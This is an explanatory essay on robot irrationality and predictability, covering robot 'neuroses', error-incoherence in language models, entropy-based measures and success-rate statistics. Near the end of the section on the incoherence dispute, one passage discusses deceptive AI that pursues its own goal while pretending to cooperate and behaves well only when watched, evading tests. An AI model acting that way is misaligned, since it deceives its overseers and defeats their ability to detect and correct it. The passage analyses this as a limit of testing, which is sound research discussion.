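Whether a robot's behaviour makes sense is a separate matter from whether anyone can foresee it, though people often call a machine irrational when it surprises them. A hospital delivery robot that brakes for a visitor is acting sensibly, even if nobody could have known that the visitor would step out. If the robot instead drove back and forth between two doorways all night, its behaviour would be irrational even though every nurse on the ward could predict where it would be.

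### What rationality means

One common definition of rationality requires only that an agent's preferences are consistent. Suppose a robot prefers the left corridor to the right one, the right corridor to the lift, and the lift to the left corridor. These preferences form a circle, so it has no best route. If it starts with the left corridor and each switch to a route it prefers uses 1% of its battery, it will switch to the lift, then to the right corridor, then back to the left one, using 3% of its battery in total.

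Another definition requires an agent to act well on the information it has. Suppose the left corridor takes 60 seconds when it is clear and 180 seconds when beds block it, while the right corridor always takes 100 seconds. If the robot's records show that beds block the left corridor on 20% of trips, the expected time there is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 180 = 84 seconds. Turning left is therefore rational even on a day when beds turn out to be in the way, so a single bad result is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Turning right is better only if the chance of a blockage is above one third.

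A robot can be irrational under one of the two definitions but not the other. For example, a robot that always prefers the route with the most collisions has consistent preferences, so we can call it irrational only if we assume that its goal is to deliver medicine.

Both definitions also leave out the time and computing power needed to make a decision. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s for agents with limited time, information and computing power. Suppose the controller needs 10 seconds to find the fastest route, which is on average 4 seconds faster than the first acceptable route it finds. The robot will then arrive sooner, on average, if it takes the first acceptable route. Simon called choosing the first acceptable option "satisficing".

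Here, behaviour is irrational if it serves the agent's goals badly, given what the agent knows and how much it can compute, or if it fits no consistent goal.

### How emergence, irrationality and predictability differ

Emergence concerns how behaviour arises. The test for it asks whether the design rules mention the behaviour and whether it is obvious from them, not whether it is useful. Irrationality concerns how well the behaviour serves a goal, and predictability concerns whether a given predictor can foresee it. A robot can be rational or irrational and also predictable or unpredictable, in any combination:

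| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational** | A delivery robot follows its line to the ward | A security robot picks its next site with a quantum device, so intruders cannot time their visits |
| **Irrational** | A robot moves back and forth between two spots forever | A robot dithers between two equally fast corridors because noise in its camera keeps changing its choice |

Emergent behaviour can also be useful or useless. Robots that gather scattered objects into one heap do something useful that none of their rules specifies. *Instability and Irrationality* (Egerton, Zamudio and colleagues, 2009) describes a useless case, in which the lights in a home keep turning on and off because of how the devices' rules interact.

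For example, two lamps can blink forever even though each follows a reasonable rule. The hall lamp copies the landing lamp, so that nobody walks from a lit landing into a dark hall. The landing lamp does the opposite of the hall lamp, to save power. Both lamps check each other once a second, and both start off. After one second, the landing lamp is on. After two, both are on. After three, only the hall lamp is on. After four, both are off again, and the cycle repeats.

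With two lamps, the blinking is easy to work out. Egerton and colleagues write that, in general, theory cannot predict whether a set of rules will cause such a cycle. But anyone who knows the rules and the starting state can simulate what happens next, so these cycles are unpredictable only in practice.

Egerton and colleagues prevent the cycles without predicting them. Their program maps which devices depend on which others, looks for closed loops in the map, and locks one device in each loop. It chooses the device with the fewest connections, to disturb the rest as little as possible. In a simulated grid of 4 × 4 × 4 devices with 20 linked loops, locking these devices stopped the blinking.

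### Fourteen robot "neuroses"

A single robot can also get stuck. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, lists 14 ways this can happen and names many of them after human disorders. In the examples, a robot has to get from a starting cell to a goal on a small grid.

| Howard's name | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Action flip-flop | Keeps changing its first step between two nearly equal routes |
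| Plan churn | Rewrites the start of its route again and again for almost no gain |
| Perseveration loop | Cycles through two or three positions |
| Paralysis | Keeps planning but never takes the first step |
| Hypervigilance | Stops to re-evaluate whenever two options are close |
| Futile search | Moves a lot without getting nearer to its goal |
| Belief incoherence | Follows two planning programs that disagree about the next step |
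| Tie-break thrash | Switches between two equal ways around a small obstacle |
| Corridor thrashing | Turns back at the entrance to one long corridor to try another |
| Optimality compulsion | Delays moving while it looks for improvements of less than 1% |
| Metric mismatch | Relies on cost estimates that its own journeys contradict |
| Policy oscillation | Alternates between a risky short route and a safe long one as its priorities drift |
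| Myopic ping-pong | Turns around each time it discovers a little more of the map |
| Exploration paralysis | Stays in the mapped area although its goal is outside it |

Several entries overlap. For example, in flip-flop, tie-break thrash and corridor thrashing, the robot switches between nearly equal routes because of some tiny factor. Howard traces most of the problems to three conditions: near-ties between plans, frequent replanning with nothing holding the robot to its last decision, and either a limited view or drifting priorities.

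If a robot turns around because it has just discovered a serious hazard, Howard counts this as adaptation. Changing course is neurotic only if the robot reacts to differences too small to matter.

Some of the causes are also deterministic. For example, a planner may choose between two equal routes according to the order in which it happened to store them, and a copy with the same stored data would make the same choice.

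### An irrational robot that anyone can predict

In Howard's example of a perseveration loop, a robot moves back and forth between two cells forever. Each cell has a "fear" value, and at every step the robot moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest value. Cell A has a value of 0.1, and its neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the robot moves from A to the cell with 0.3, cell B. B's neighbours are A and two cells with values of 0.4, so the robot moves back to A. The values around A have not changed, so it moves to B again.

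This behaviour is irrational because the robot never gets closer to its goal, but it is highly predictable. If the robot starts in A, it is in A after every even number of steps and in B after every odd number, so after 1,000,001 steps it will be in B. We can work this out without simulating the steps, so the loop is not weakly emergent.

One of Howard's remedies is to forbid the robot to undo its last move, so from B it has to go to one of the cells with a value of 0.4. Another is to add a penalty for going back. In this example, the penalty must be greater than 0.3 so that A's value plus the penalty exceeds 0.4. Neither remedy guarantees that the robot reaches its goal, because the cells further on could trap it in a longer loop.

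A little randomness would also help the robot escape the loop, making it less predictable and more rational. If the robot ignored its rule on 10% of its visits to B and moved to one of the other cells instead, the chance that it was still in the loop after 20 visits would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

### Learned avoidance

Howard also simulated an agent that develops something like a phobia. It lives on a 10 × 10 grid and looks for food when hungry. It can detect all the food but cannot distinguish which items are poisonous. After eating poison or finding too little food, it marks cells with a bad memory, and its route planner adds a penalty for these marks.

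In one example, the agent took 12 moves to reach food that was only 10 moves away. In another, it went to food five moves away although other food was only four moves away. In the log of the second example, the planner added 2.8 for bad memories to the five moves, for a total of 7.8. The shorter route had about 1.5 times as many bad memories, which at the same rate would add 4.0 to its four moves, for a total of 8.0. The longer route therefore had a slightly lower total, which explains the agent's choice.

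The agent was therefore consistent, and anyone with its map of bad memories could have predicted the detour. Howard calls such behaviour irrational only from the standpoint of an observer who knows that the shorter route was safe. The evidence is two examples from one simple simulation, which show that a planner can develop this problem but not how often real robots do.

### Fixing the neuroses

Most of Howard's fixes combine a few simple rules. The robot commits to its plan for several steps. It switches only if a new plan is better by a fixed margin. It averages costs that fluctuate over time, and it always breaks ties the same way. It may abandon its commitment if there is danger, it discovers something new, or another plan turns out to be much better.

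A delivery robot choosing between two almost equally fast corridors may switch its choice with every new scan. If it switches only when that would save at least one second, it will keep to its first choice and lose almost no time. This rule makes the robot both more rational and easier to predict, although noise may still determine its first choice.

Howard warns that such rules correct the visible behaviour without fixing its cause. A robot may still waste time in ways that no single rule detects, and the rules above would not help the agent that avoids harmless cells, because it never dithers. Howard therefore proposes a program that evolves difficult test worlds, keeping those in which the robot behaves worst. Engineers would then add a small set of readable rules between the controller and the motors, and retrain the controller until it behaves well without them. Howard explains how to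 measure whether these fixes work but reports no test results for them.

### Is some irrationality useful?

Improbable Research's *Towards irrational robots* quotes a chapter by Syed Ahson and Andrzej Buller, who argue that "a bit of irrationality" may help a robot to survive and to develop its mind. They concede that investors are unlikely to welcome a robot that deliberately exposes itself to danger or visibly hesitates, but they think such behaviour may be necessary for a robot to develop further than its designers could develop it by hand.

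The argument draws on an approach that *Machine Psychodynamics* (Buller, 2006) describes in detail. In this approach, a robot has internal "tensions", such as boredom or fear, and a "pleasure" signal that rises when a tension drops quickly and then slowly fades. The robot learns to repeat whatever produced the signal. Since a tension has to build up before it can drop, the robot sometimes seeks out danger just to escape from it.

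Buller describes a simulation in which two colonies of creatures, surrounded by an unsafe zone, were running out of food. One colony looked only for food and died out. The creatures in the other had evolved to enter the unsafe zone for the pleasure of getting out again, and they found a new place to live. The only source Buller cites for this result is a personal communication from a colleague. The result also depends on the simulated world, because the adventurous creatures would have gained nothing if there had been no food beyond the zone.

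It is also doubtful that these creatures were irrational. If the food at home is certain to run out, even a 10% chance of surviving a crossing is better than staying. A creature that does not know this may still do well to explore now and then, in case conditions change. Taking risks may look pointless each time but be a sensible habit overall, and such behaviour is closer to bounded rationality than to irrationality.

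Buller's case for hesitation is more clearly about irrational choices. Two urges compete to control a robot, and each suppresses the other. Every two seconds, a coin toss for each urge decides whether it gets any input. The strong urge gains 0.5 from heads and the weak one 0.31, and both constantly lose 0.2. Without the mutual suppression, the strong urge would gain 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.05 on average, while the weak one would lose 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.045. The strong urge is usually in control, but the weak urge can take over for a while if it gets heads and the strong one gets tails enough times in a row. Three such tosses in a row have a chance of 1 in 64, so these runs are rare but recur.

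The robot then does something it ranks lower, at a moment nobody can predict without knowing the coin tosses. Buller thinks the robot may learn things this way that a sensible robot would never find out. In another simulation, a robot with competing urges stopped punching a ball to look at its battery charger, went back to the ball, and then suddenly gave up and went to recharge. This shows that such a robot can hesitate, but not that hesitating helps it learn more.

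Egerton and colleagues make a similar conjecture. They suggest giving a service robot several "personas", each a set of behaviours, and letting a model based on quantum mechanics sometimes activate a persona other than the one best suited to the situation. They expected such a robot to perform better than an ordinary one but had not yet tested this. Unlike the blinking of the lamps, this irrationality would be part of the design, so it would not be emergent.

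### Odd goals or poor reasoning?

Calling any of these robots irrational assumes that we know what it is trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot tell us. They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents its goal, and a planner *p*, which turns the goal into behaviour. Together they must produce the behaviour π that we observe:

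*p*(*R*) = π

Suppose that the delivery robot always turns right, although the left corridor is faster. It may want to arrive quickly but reason badly, or it may want to avoid people and reason well. There are also stranger explanations that fit anything a robot does:

- The robot is perfectly rational, and its goal gives 1 point for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else.
- The robot is perfectly anti-rational, meaning that it always chooses the worst option by its own standard, and its goal gives −1 point for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else.
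- The robot has no goal, and its planner simply produces these actions.

More observations cannot tell these explanations apart, because all of them agree with every action the robot takes. Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the strange ones either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that they are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Every full explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the robot's behaviour, and the strange ones contain little else. To rule them out, we have to assume something about how the robot reasons or what goals it is likely to have. Predictors who take the intentional stance do this when they assume that a machine acts rationally.

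The same ambiguity applies to Howard's agent. Its memory marks may be part of its goal, if we say that it dislikes the marked cells, or part of its reasoning, if we say that it wrongly believes they are dangerous. Its program contains only a number that the planner adds to the cost, so even an engineer who can read the program has to decide whether to call that number a dislike or a belief.

The ambiguity often does not matter for prediction, because two explanations that predict the same behaviour give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ once someone changes the robot. With a better planner, the robot will turn left if its goal was to arrive quickly, but keep turning right if its goal was to avoid people. Engineers could find out which it does by testing the new controller, so the uncertainty comes from a lack of information, not a limit in principle.

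### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If we know what a machine is supposed to do, we can measure how it fails without knowing its goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems tend to fail in the same way each time, as they would if they consistently pursued the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They use a standard formula from statistics:

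ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

The error is the average squared distance from the target. The bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and the variance is the average squared distance between the individual results and their own average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = VARIANCE / ERROR

It is between 0 and 1. For a set of questions, they add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

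Suppose three robots are meant to stop at a mark on the floor. Robot A always stops 10 cm to the right. Robot B stops 10 cm to the left or right, with equal probability. Robot C stops 14 cm to the right or 2 cm to the left, also with equal probability. On average, Robot C stops 6 cm to the right, and each stop is 8 cm from that average.

| Robot | Bias² (cm²) | Variance (cm²) | Error (cm²) | Error-incoherence |
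|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |

All three have the same error, but they need different remedies. An engineer can eliminate robot A's error by moving its target 10 cm to the left. Any shift in robot B's target increases its error; a shift of 5 cm, for example, raises it from 100 to 125. An observer can also predict with certainty where robot A will stop next, but can give only the odds for robot B unless they know what makes it go left or right.

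### What the tests found

Hägele and colleagues tested language models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software bugs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Unless they state otherwise, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they ran each question three times with each of 10 different sets of worked examples.

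The formula requires a measure of distance from the target. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version that compares probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. For software, they recorded which automatic tests each attempted repair passed, and the target was to pass all of them. Some of the safety questions were open-ended and had no correct answer, so for those they measured only how much the answers varied.

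Their clearest result is that, for every task and model, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so they also compared answers to the same question, splitting them into a half with shorter reasoning and a half with longer reasoning. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

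As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general knowledge questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed equally incoherent or became more so, though the trend was noisy. Total error fell on both sets of questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to this point on average, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

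Two methods reduced error-incoherence. Changing a setting to let the models reason for longer helped slightly in most cases, but this effect was much smaller than the harm from natural differences in reasoning length. Averaging several answers worked better, because the variance of an average of *n* independent answers is *n* times smaller than that of a single answer. If robot B made four independent plans and drove to the average of their stopping points, its variance would fall from 100 to 25, and its typical error from 10 cm to 5 cm. This works only before the robot moves, because it cannot undo a collision by averaging it with later attempts.

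Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also think researchers should worry relatively more about training AI on badly chosen goals, since these would produce consistent errors.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

Many critics object to the word "incoherent". In everyday language, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, whereas the study measures only what share of the errors varies between runs. A blog post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent, although it makes hardly any errors. A robot that always stops within a millimetre of its mark, sometimes on one side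 and sometimes on the other, gets the same maximum incoherence score as robot B.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, agreed about the broken model. He replied that the measure describes what the errors are like, not how large they are, and that the team had revised its summary to make this clear. He also thought the model with the tiny bias would be in a much better position, because any bad behaviour would be inconsistent across runs and over time. Another team member accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "consistency of errors across samples" would be more precise.

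A related criticism is that variation can be the best strategy. A robot that patrols at random is effective because it is unpredictable, but if we scored it by how often it visits one particular site, nearly all of its "error" could be variance. The measure is useful only if the target describes what we want, such as the number of intruders the robot catches.

Critics also say the study overemphasises the results in which larger models were more incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three kinds of evidence show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. These are the small networks and a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. But the survey measures opinions, and the small networks did only one artificial task. The evidence for real language models remains mixed. Sohl-Dickstein's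 more modest claim, that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent, fits the data better.

The result about longer reasoning is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. One critic suggests that even comparisons within a single question do not fully remove the question's effect. A long argument can make almost any answer look plausible, while a short one may do so for only one or two, so errors would vary more after long reasoning whoever was reasoning. This objection weakens the claim that long reasoning makes models less coherent, but it does not undermine the correlation, which is all a forecaster needs.

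The measure may also combine several kinds of failure. Another critic distinguishes models that lose track of an early instruction, models that fail to look for information they need, and models that have all the information but weigh it badly. Suppose a nurse tells a robot in the morning that a ward has closed, and the robot drives there in the afternoon. If a reminder just before the trip prevents the mistake, the robot had lost track of the instruction. If the robot still goes, the problem is how it weighs the instruction against its other goals. Error-incoherence alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

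The most serious disagreement is about far more capable AI. One objection in the blog post is that the study leaves out deceptive AI, which would pursue its own goal while pretending to cooperate. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want. But the tests will miss this bias if the AI behaves well whenever people are watching, because they detect it only in situations where the AI pursues its goal. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that trends measured in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. Such trends are a reasonable starting point for forecasting the errors that the tests can detect.

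### From language models to robots

All of these tests used language models, not robots. They are most relevant to robots that get their plans from such models, but a robot's body and surroundings can change how its errors accumulate.

Suppose robot C makes 100 moves in a row without checking its position, and each move has the same error as its stops. Its consistent error of 6 cm per move adds up to 600 cm. Its random errors partly cancel out, so they add up to only about 80 cm (8 × √100). Variance then makes up less than 2% of the squared error, compared with 64% after one move. Error-incoherence therefore falls as the robot makes more moves, whereas it rose in the language models. Variance can grow faster if an early difference changes everything that follows, as it does when a language model picks a different word or a robot takes a different corridor. Feedback can keep both kinds of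 error small.

A high error-incoherence also does not show that failures are unpredictable in principle. Hägele and colleagues varied the answers partly by giving each run a different seed and partly by changing the worked examples, so a predictor with full access could reproduce every wrong answer. Robot B has an error-incoherence of 1 whether it chooses its side with a seeded program or a quantum device, but only the quantum device makes the robot's next stop unpredictable in principle.

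## How unpredictability is measured

Error-incoherence measures how much of a robot's error comes from variation between runs, so it requires a target to compare the robot's behaviour with. A security robot that patrols at random has no correct next site, so error-incoherence can't be applied to its choice of site. Information-theoretic measures don't need a target because they depend only on the probability of each behaviour.

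### Entropy, entropy rate and excess entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about an outcome before we see it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If a robot is equally likely to turn left or right, the entropy of its next turn is 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If it turns left 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. If it always turns left, the entropy is 0.

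This formula ignores the order of the turns. A robot that strictly alternates between left and right turns left half the time, so a single turn has an entropy of 1 bit, yet anyone who saw the last turn knows the next one. The entropy rate takes the past into account. Let *H*ₘ be the entropy of a whole sequence of *m* turns. The entropy rate *h* is the uncertainty that one more turn adds when the sequence is already very long:

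*h* = lim (*H*ₘ₊₁ − *H*ₘ) as *m* → ∞

Excess entropy is the information that the past gives about the future. Someone who has just started watching a robot is more uncertain about its first few turns than someone who has watched it for a year. Excess entropy adds up this extra uncertainty:

*E* = lim (*H*ₘ − *mh*) as *m* → ∞

For example, suppose a robot repeats its last turn 90% of the time. The first turn has an entropy of 1 bit, because a newcomer has no idea what it will be. Each later turn adds only 0.47 bits, because the newcomer has seen the one before it. The entropy of *m* turns is 1 + 0.47(*m* − 1). The entropy rate is 0.47 bits per turn, and the excess entropy is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

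| How the robot turns | Entropy rate (bits per turn) | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 |
| Left, right, left, right | 0 | 1 |
| Left, left, right, right, then again from the start | 0 | 2 |
| Repeats its last turn 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Left 90% of the time, whatever it did before | 0.47 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1 | 0 |

Researchers often measure complexity by excess entropy, and the table shows that complexity differs from unpredictability. The first three robots are perfectly predictable, but the third has the most complex pattern. The coin-tossing robot is the hardest to predict and has no pattern. A robot with intricate movements may therefore be easy to predict for anyone who has watched it long enough to learn the pattern.

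### From entropy to the best possible accuracy

A hospital manager may want to know how often a forecast can be right, which bits do not show directly. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, review a way to convert one into the other. If a robot has *C* possible next steps and an entropy rate of *h*, nobody who sees only its past steps can guess the next one correctly more often than a share Π of the time, where

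*h* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (*C* − 1)

For the robot that repeats its last turn 90% of the time, *C* is 2, so the last term is zero and Π is 90%. For a patrol robot that chooses evenly among four sites, *h* is 2 bits and Π is 25%. Both values are exact. Song and colleagues, who introduced the method, applied it to records of which phone masts carried people's calls, and found that a forecaster could predict people's movements with up to 93% accuracy.

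The formula can also give a limit that is far too high, because it treats all the steps except the most likely one as equally probable. Suppose a delivery robot serves ten wards, but after each ward it goes to one of only two others, with equal probability. Its entropy rate is 1 bit, and the formula gives a limit of about 86%. Someone who has seen only its past deliveries can't predict the next ward with more than 50% accuracy.

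To use the formula, we also have to estimate the entropy rate from a record. Song and colleagues used a method from data compression. Starting at each point in the record, it finds the shortest stretch of steps that has not occurred before. In a repetitive record these stretches are long, because nearly all the short ones have already occurred. The estimated entropy rate is the base-2 logarithm of the record's length divided by the average length of these stretches. In a record of 1,000 turns, an average of 10 turns gives about 1 bit per turn (9.97/10), and 21 turns gives about 0.47. The estimate becomes exact only as the record grows without limit.

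The accuracy limit applies only to people who predict from the record alone. An engineer with a copy of the controller may predict much more accurately.

### Why the numbers depend on resolution

A turn has only two possible outcomes, so its entropy is easy to calculate. A position or a joint angle can take any value, and its entropy depends on how finely we measure it. If a robot is equally likely to be anywhere in a 40-metre corridor, its position has an entropy of log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits to the nearest metre and log₂ 4,000 ≈ 12 bits to the nearest centimetre. The finer measurement raises the entropy without making the robot any harder to predict.

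Martius and Olbrich (2018), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, worked out how the measures change as the resolution ε, the smallest difference we can detect, gets finer. Deterministic and noisy behaviour change in opposite ways:

| | Entropy rate at finer resolution | Excess entropy at finer resolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | Settles at a fixed value | Keeps growing |
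| **Noisy** | Keeps growing | Settles at a fixed value |

In a deterministic system, a more precise measurement of the present always gives more information about the future. The excess entropy is roughly

*E* = constant − *D* log₂ ε

Each time we halve ε, the excess entropy grows by *D* bits, where *D* is the dimension of the movement, or roughly how many numbers we need to describe where the robot is in that movement. In a noisy system, the extra digits we get by halving ε mostly describe the noise. The past does not determine these digits, so they add to the entropy rate instead of the excess entropy.

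The fixed entropy rate of a deterministic system may be above zero, so a positive rate does not prove that a system is random. In a chaotic system, differences too small to measure grow until they become visible, at a rate that the Lyapunov exponent describes. Someone forecasting from measurements of any fixed precision therefore keeps getting new information, even though no step involves chance.

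Martius and Olbrich tested their method on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. Without noise, they estimated a dimension of 2.11, close to the established value of 2.06. When they added a little noise at every step, the system still looked deterministic at coarse resolution but looked random at fine resolution. With noise of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, the change came at resolutions of 0.12, 0.23 and 0.45, so doubling the noise roughly doubled the scale at which it occurred. The same movement may therefore be deterministic when measured to the nearest centimetre but random when measured to the nearest millimetre.

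### A snake and a six-legged robot

Martius and Olbrich then measured two simulated robots, a snake with eight segments and an insect-like hexapod with 18 motorised joints. Neither robot had a task, and both used a simplified version of the learning rule that had made the ring-shaped Armband robot roll. For each behaviour, Martius and Olbrich analysed about a million readings from a single joint, since its movement depends on the rest of the body.

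The snake learned to roll sideways and to crawl. Martius and Olbrich found that at coarse resolution both movements had a dimension of about 1, so a single number, how far the snake was through its cycle, was enough to describe each of them. At finer resolution, the crawling was more complex, with a dimension of about 2.5.

Researchers stopped the hexapod's learning after two, four and eight minutes and recorded what it did each time. It moved up and down after two minutes, was starting to jump after four, and was jumping with its whole body after eight. The table gives the results, with information converted to bits. Core complexity is the part of the excess entropy that does not depend on resolution.

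| Learning time | Dimension (coarse) | Core complexity (coarse) | Predictive information at the finest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.25 | 1.2 | about 13 |
| 4 minutes | 3.36 | 5.6 | about 8 |
| 8 minutes | 3.45 | 6.9 | about 6 |

The behaviour became more complex with learning by the first two measures but simpler by the last, which is the figure researchers usually report. Martius and Olbrich explain that noise in the movement also increased, and that noise hides the pattern at the finest resolution. A single figure without a stated resolution can therefore give the opposite of the right answer.

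The increase between two and four minutes is clear, but the further increase in core complexity, from 5.6 to 6.9 bits, is within the margin of error, which is 1.5 bits for the last figure. The hexapod's data did not divide neatly into deterministic and noisy ranges, so Martius and Olbrich had to rely partly on rules of thumb. A higher excess entropy means that the robot's past gave more information about its future, so more complexity does not mean that it became less predictable.

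### Measuring a predictor's surprise

Entropy depends on the robot's probabilities, but surprise depends on what a particular predictor believed beforehand. Yampolskiy suggests measuring the unpredictability of AI by "Bayesian surprise", which is how far an observation changes the predictor's beliefs. The usual formula compares the probability of each explanation before and after the observation:

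surprise = Σ *P*(after) log₂ [*P*(after) / *P*(before)]

Suppose the hospital porter thinks it equally likely that the delivery robot avoids the lifts at noon because of crowds or because of the time. When lunch moves to one o'clock and the robot uses the lifts at noon, the porter becomes certain that it detects crowds, so the surprise is log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit. For a porter who had been 90% sure that the time was the reason, the surprise would be log₂ (1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits. When the robot does the same thing the next day, neither porter's beliefs change, so the surprise is 0.

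Bayesian surprise measures how much a predictor learns from an observation, so it is a poor measure of chance. Someone who knows that a patrol robot chooses each visit at random, with equal probability, from four sites can't predict its next visit, but learns nothing new about the robot from seeing it. The Bayesian surprise is therefore 0 after every visit, although the entropy rate is as high as it can be with four sites.

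Yampolskiy adds, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The two porters are a counterexample, because one was more than three times as surprised as the other even though they may be equally intelligent.

### Scoring forecasts

A more direct approach is to have people or programs forecast what the robot will do, then score them by the probability they gave to what it did. A common penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is that probability. The penalty is zero for a probability of 100%, 1 bit for 50%, and infinite for 0%.

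We can compare three forecasters on the robot that repeats its last turn 90% of the time:

| Probability given to a repeat | Penalty if it repeats | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.68 |

The best average, 0.47 bits, is the robot's entropy rate. No forecaster who sees only the past turns can beat it in the long run, and the other two do worse because their probabilities are wrong. The third is right about the direction but too confident, so it scores very badly on the 10% of turns when the robot does something else.

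If a forecaster's average penalty is lower than the entropy rate estimated from the record, either the estimate left out a pattern or the forecaster knows something that is not in the record. For example, an engineer who runs a copy of the controller, including its random seed, could get an average penalty of 0 on the same robot.

Scoring works for any predictor and any robot, even if no one understands how either works. But it only shows how well the predictors tested have done. If they all do badly, a better one may still exist.

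### What a success rate leaves out

Most robot tests record only whether the robot succeeded. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported how well several language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, loading a washing machine and fitting a part onto a cart. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

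The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If we treat the episodes as independent attempts with the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is roughly 51% to 70%. The next two models, with 43 and 41 successes, were clearly worse.

But the chance of success varied by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus and cart tasks, while no model got a single item of laundry to stay in the washing machine. Much of the apparent unpredictability came from mixing easy and hard tasks. If you know only the overall success rate of 61%, the outcome of each episode is almost as uncertain as a coin toss (0.96 bits, compared with 1 bit), but if you also know which task is next, you can predict the piano and laundry results with confidence.

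The range of 51% to 70% is also a poor guide to results on ten other tasks, which might include more tasks like the piano or more like the laundry. Since every episode had a new scene, the results don't show whether the robot would do the same thing twice in the same scene.

Pooling has the same effect with physical robots. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot arm succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts with its camera in a position used in training, but in only 48 of 90 with the camera in a new position. From the new position, it succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at closing a laptop, 17 of 30 at putting a battery in a box and 5 of 30 at taking headphones off a stand. An observer who knows the task and the camera position can estimate the chance of success much more accurately than one who knows only the total.

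A success rate also doesn't measure how well a robot did the job. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) found that learned controllers with similar success rates could differ greatly in the quality of their movements. One robot may set a cup down gently while another drops it from a height, and both count as successes.

### How many trials are enough?

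A robot can do well in a small test by luck. A survey, *Physical AI* (2026), calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials show only that a robot's true success rate is probably at least 83.2%. A robot with exactly that rate would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (0.832²⁰). By the same calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's ten out of ten on the piano shows only that its true rate is probably at least 69%.

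According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per controller. Many tests of physical robots use far fewer. *HAF-VLA* (2026), for example, reports ten runs per task for each controller. One success in ten runs gives a 95% range of 2% to 40% for the true success rate.

More trials help only if they vary the source of unpredictability being measured. *Physical AI* points out that repeating a trial shows how much one controller varies from run to run, while retraining it with different random numbers shows how much the results of training vary. New scenes, robots and operators add further variation. Trials may also be less independent than they seem. If an operator sets up all 20 trials on one afternoon in the same light, 20 successes may be weak evidence of how the robot will perform the next morning.

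### Running the same scene again

Researchers have to repeat exactly the same scene to isolate the variation caused by the controller itself. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did this in simulation with GR00T-N1.5, a learned controller. GR00T-N1.5 produces its movements by refining random noise step by step, so it can act differently in identical situations.

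The researchers ran each scene 10 to 100 times and repeated the whole experiment ten times for each number of runs. Success rates varied less with more runs, but still fluctuated by 2% to 3%. Even with a fixed seed, the result depended on which seed they picked. The paper concludes that extra trials cannot completely remove this randomness.

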